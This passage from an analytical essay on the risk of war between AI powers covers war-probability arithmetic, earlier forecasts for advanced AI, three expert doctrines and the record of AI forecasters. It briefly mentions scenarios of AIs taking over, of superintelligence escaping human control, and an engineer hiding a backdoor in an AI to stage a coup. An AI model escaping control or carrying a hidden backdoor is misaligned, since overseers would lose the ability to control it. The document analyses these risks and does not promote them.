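Estimating the chance of war also requires estimating how likely each strategy is to lead to one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt at dominance has a 30% chance of leading to a major war and an attempt at a balance has a 10% chance. If the leading project has a 2/3 chance of attempting dominance and a 1/3 chance of attempting a balance, as the author estimates, the total chance of war is 23%. If the two attempts were equally likely, it would be 20%. With the original 2/3 and 1/3, but with good inspections or credible promises halving the 30% to 15%, it would be 13%. With these numbers, making a bid for dominance less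 alarming to rivals reduces the risk more than making it somewhat less likely.

Delaney's 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down also comes from multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. This method helps people see which step they disagree about, but small errors compound. If three probabilities could each be anywhere from 45% to 75%, their product could range from 9% to 42%.

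### Earlier dates for advanced AI

The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI much earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even the member who expected the fastest progress gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters also now give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

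Their main evidence was a report from METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts now think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many skeptics. Most of these changes of view followed the same METR report, so they are not independent evidence.

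Earlier dates could make war more likely mainly because they give governments less time to prepare. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment made this argument about nuclear deterrence in a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, saying that if AI improves faster than states can adapt, there will be periods when their nuclear forces are vulnerable. For example, a country that needs until 2031 to protect its forces would be ready in time if its rival got superhuman AI that year, but could be vulnerable for up to three years if the rival got it in 2028.

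Winter-Levy adds that the country might not know it was vulnerable. It would notice if its rival filled the ocean with sensors, but not if the rival used AI to get more information from satellite images it already had. Not knowing could keep the country from panicking and striking first, but it would also delay the countermeasures that would make it safe. But even in a fast takeoff, the rival's military would need time to test the new system and change its plans, which would shorten the dangerous period.

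Earlier dates also leave less time to negotiate, and late negotiations usually failed in the tabletop exercises. But the speed of takeoff matters more than the date, so a slow takeoff starting in 2027 could be safer than a fast one starting in 2035. The METR report is worrying because, if AI is already speeding up AI research, takeoff may be fast as well as early.

Lifland and colleagues think that if an AI that can do the work of an AI researcher were built in the near future, China could probably steal the methods used to train it, and perhaps the AI itself. Theft would keep China close behind the United States, giving China less reason to attack but the United States more reason to fear losing its lead.

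### Three views of what AI will do

Much of the disagreement about these numbers comes from different views of what advanced AI will be like. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* sorts experts into three camps: "dominance", "extinction" and "replacement". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. They acknowledge that many experts hedge between the camps.

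#### One winner

People in the dominance camp expect that the first country or company with superintelligence will control it and be able to neutralize all its rivals' defenses easily. If governments believed this, those behind would have a strong reason to attack early, and the leader to disarm them as soon as it could. War might then be likely but short. Amadori and colleagues add that the winner might then face a "snap coup" by whoever controlled the AI, such as an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in it.

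Winter-Levy doubts that better technology brings dominance so easily. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Its economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the risk of nuclear escalation still limits what it can make Russia do. These examples are good evidence about leads of the size seen so far, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power.

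#### Loss of control whoever leads

The extinction camp agrees that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful, but expects nobody to be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues list several people's estimates of the chance that this leads to human extinction, taken from Wikipedia:

| Person | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 95% |
| Dan Hendrycks | 80% in 2023, up from 20% in 2021 |
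| Paul Christiano | 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 50% |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% |
| Yann LeCun | 0% |

None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of war. They come from prominent people with strong opinions, not from a representative sample, and those people were not all answering the same question. Amodei's figure, for example, includes deliberate misuse of AI.

If every government shared this camp's view, none would expect to gain from winning the race, so they should find it fairly easy to agree to stop. The danger comes when governments disagree. Suppose a leader credibly offers its rival a share of the benefits, worth 60 to the rival if the leader can control its AI and 0 if it can't. Stopping the project by force is worth 40 to the rival after subtracting its losses from fighting. The rival should accept the offer if it is more than two-thirds sure that the leader can control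 its AI. If it is only 10% sure, the offer is worth just 6, and it does much better to attack. Promises to share the benefits would therefore reassure a government that fears domination but not one that fears extinction.

#### A strong but ordinary technology

The replacement camp expects AI to take over some or most human work without giving any country the power to defeat all others. Some of its members expect enormous economic changes but still expect separate states to exist. In this view, preventive war over AI would make little sense, and nuclear deterrence would continue to work. The risk of war from other causes would stay about the same, but AI would add new ways to start a war by mistake.

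In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) accuses the tech world of inventing doomsdays while ignoring a real scare between two nuclear powers. Many practitioners also worry about mistakes. In Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' survey, the top military risk was that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow, and respondents feared an accidental nuclear outcome more than a deliberate one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96% of respondents wanted people rather than AI to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

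War by mistake is a risk whichever of the three views about superintelligence is right. Preventive war is also a risk under all three, because leaders could misjudge what AI will do.

### How good the forecasts have been

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. But superforecasters aren't always the most cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, they expected AI to succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

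Forecasters have also overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they expected a score of 88% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, when the best result was 81%. But they underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores. In that case they misjudged how companies would behave, and forecasts of war depend even more on predicting behavior.

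The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had changed little since then and that they felt somewhat more confident. By November, they had concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by then.

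One surprise like this should greatly reduce confidence in a model. Suppose someone was 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought the acceleration had a 4% chance of happening if the model was sound and a 30% chance if it wasn't. That person should now be about 35% sure. The November forecasts depend partly on a version of the same model, though simpler methods gave broadly similar dates.

Predicting war between AI powers requires skill at forecasting both technology and politics, and few people have shown both. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, but most of its political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Superforecasters, by contrast, built their reputation on predicting world events but were slow to foresee AI progress.

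Forecasters can sometimes predict a war a few weeks ahead. On February 23, 2026, with a second American aircraft carrier group heading to the Middle East, the forecasting group Sentinel (2026) gave a 69% chance that the United States would strike Iran before April. The two countries were fighting in March. But those forecasters could see the ships moving and compare the situation with decades of similar crises, while forecasters considering a war among superintelligent rivals have no such movements to observe and no similar crises to compare.

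Long-range forecasts of rare events are also very hard to check. If war kills fewer than a million people in every year until late 2034, that would be only weak evidence that Samotsvety's 23% was too high. Such a decade has a 77% chance if the forecast is right and a 95% chance if the true figure is 5%.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the forecasters' skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be corrected after readers pointed out a problem with a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. A question about war between AI powers would be at least as hard to word. It would have to specify how many deaths make a conflict a war, whether a sabotage campaign counts as one, and how to tell whether an AI or its government started the fighting.
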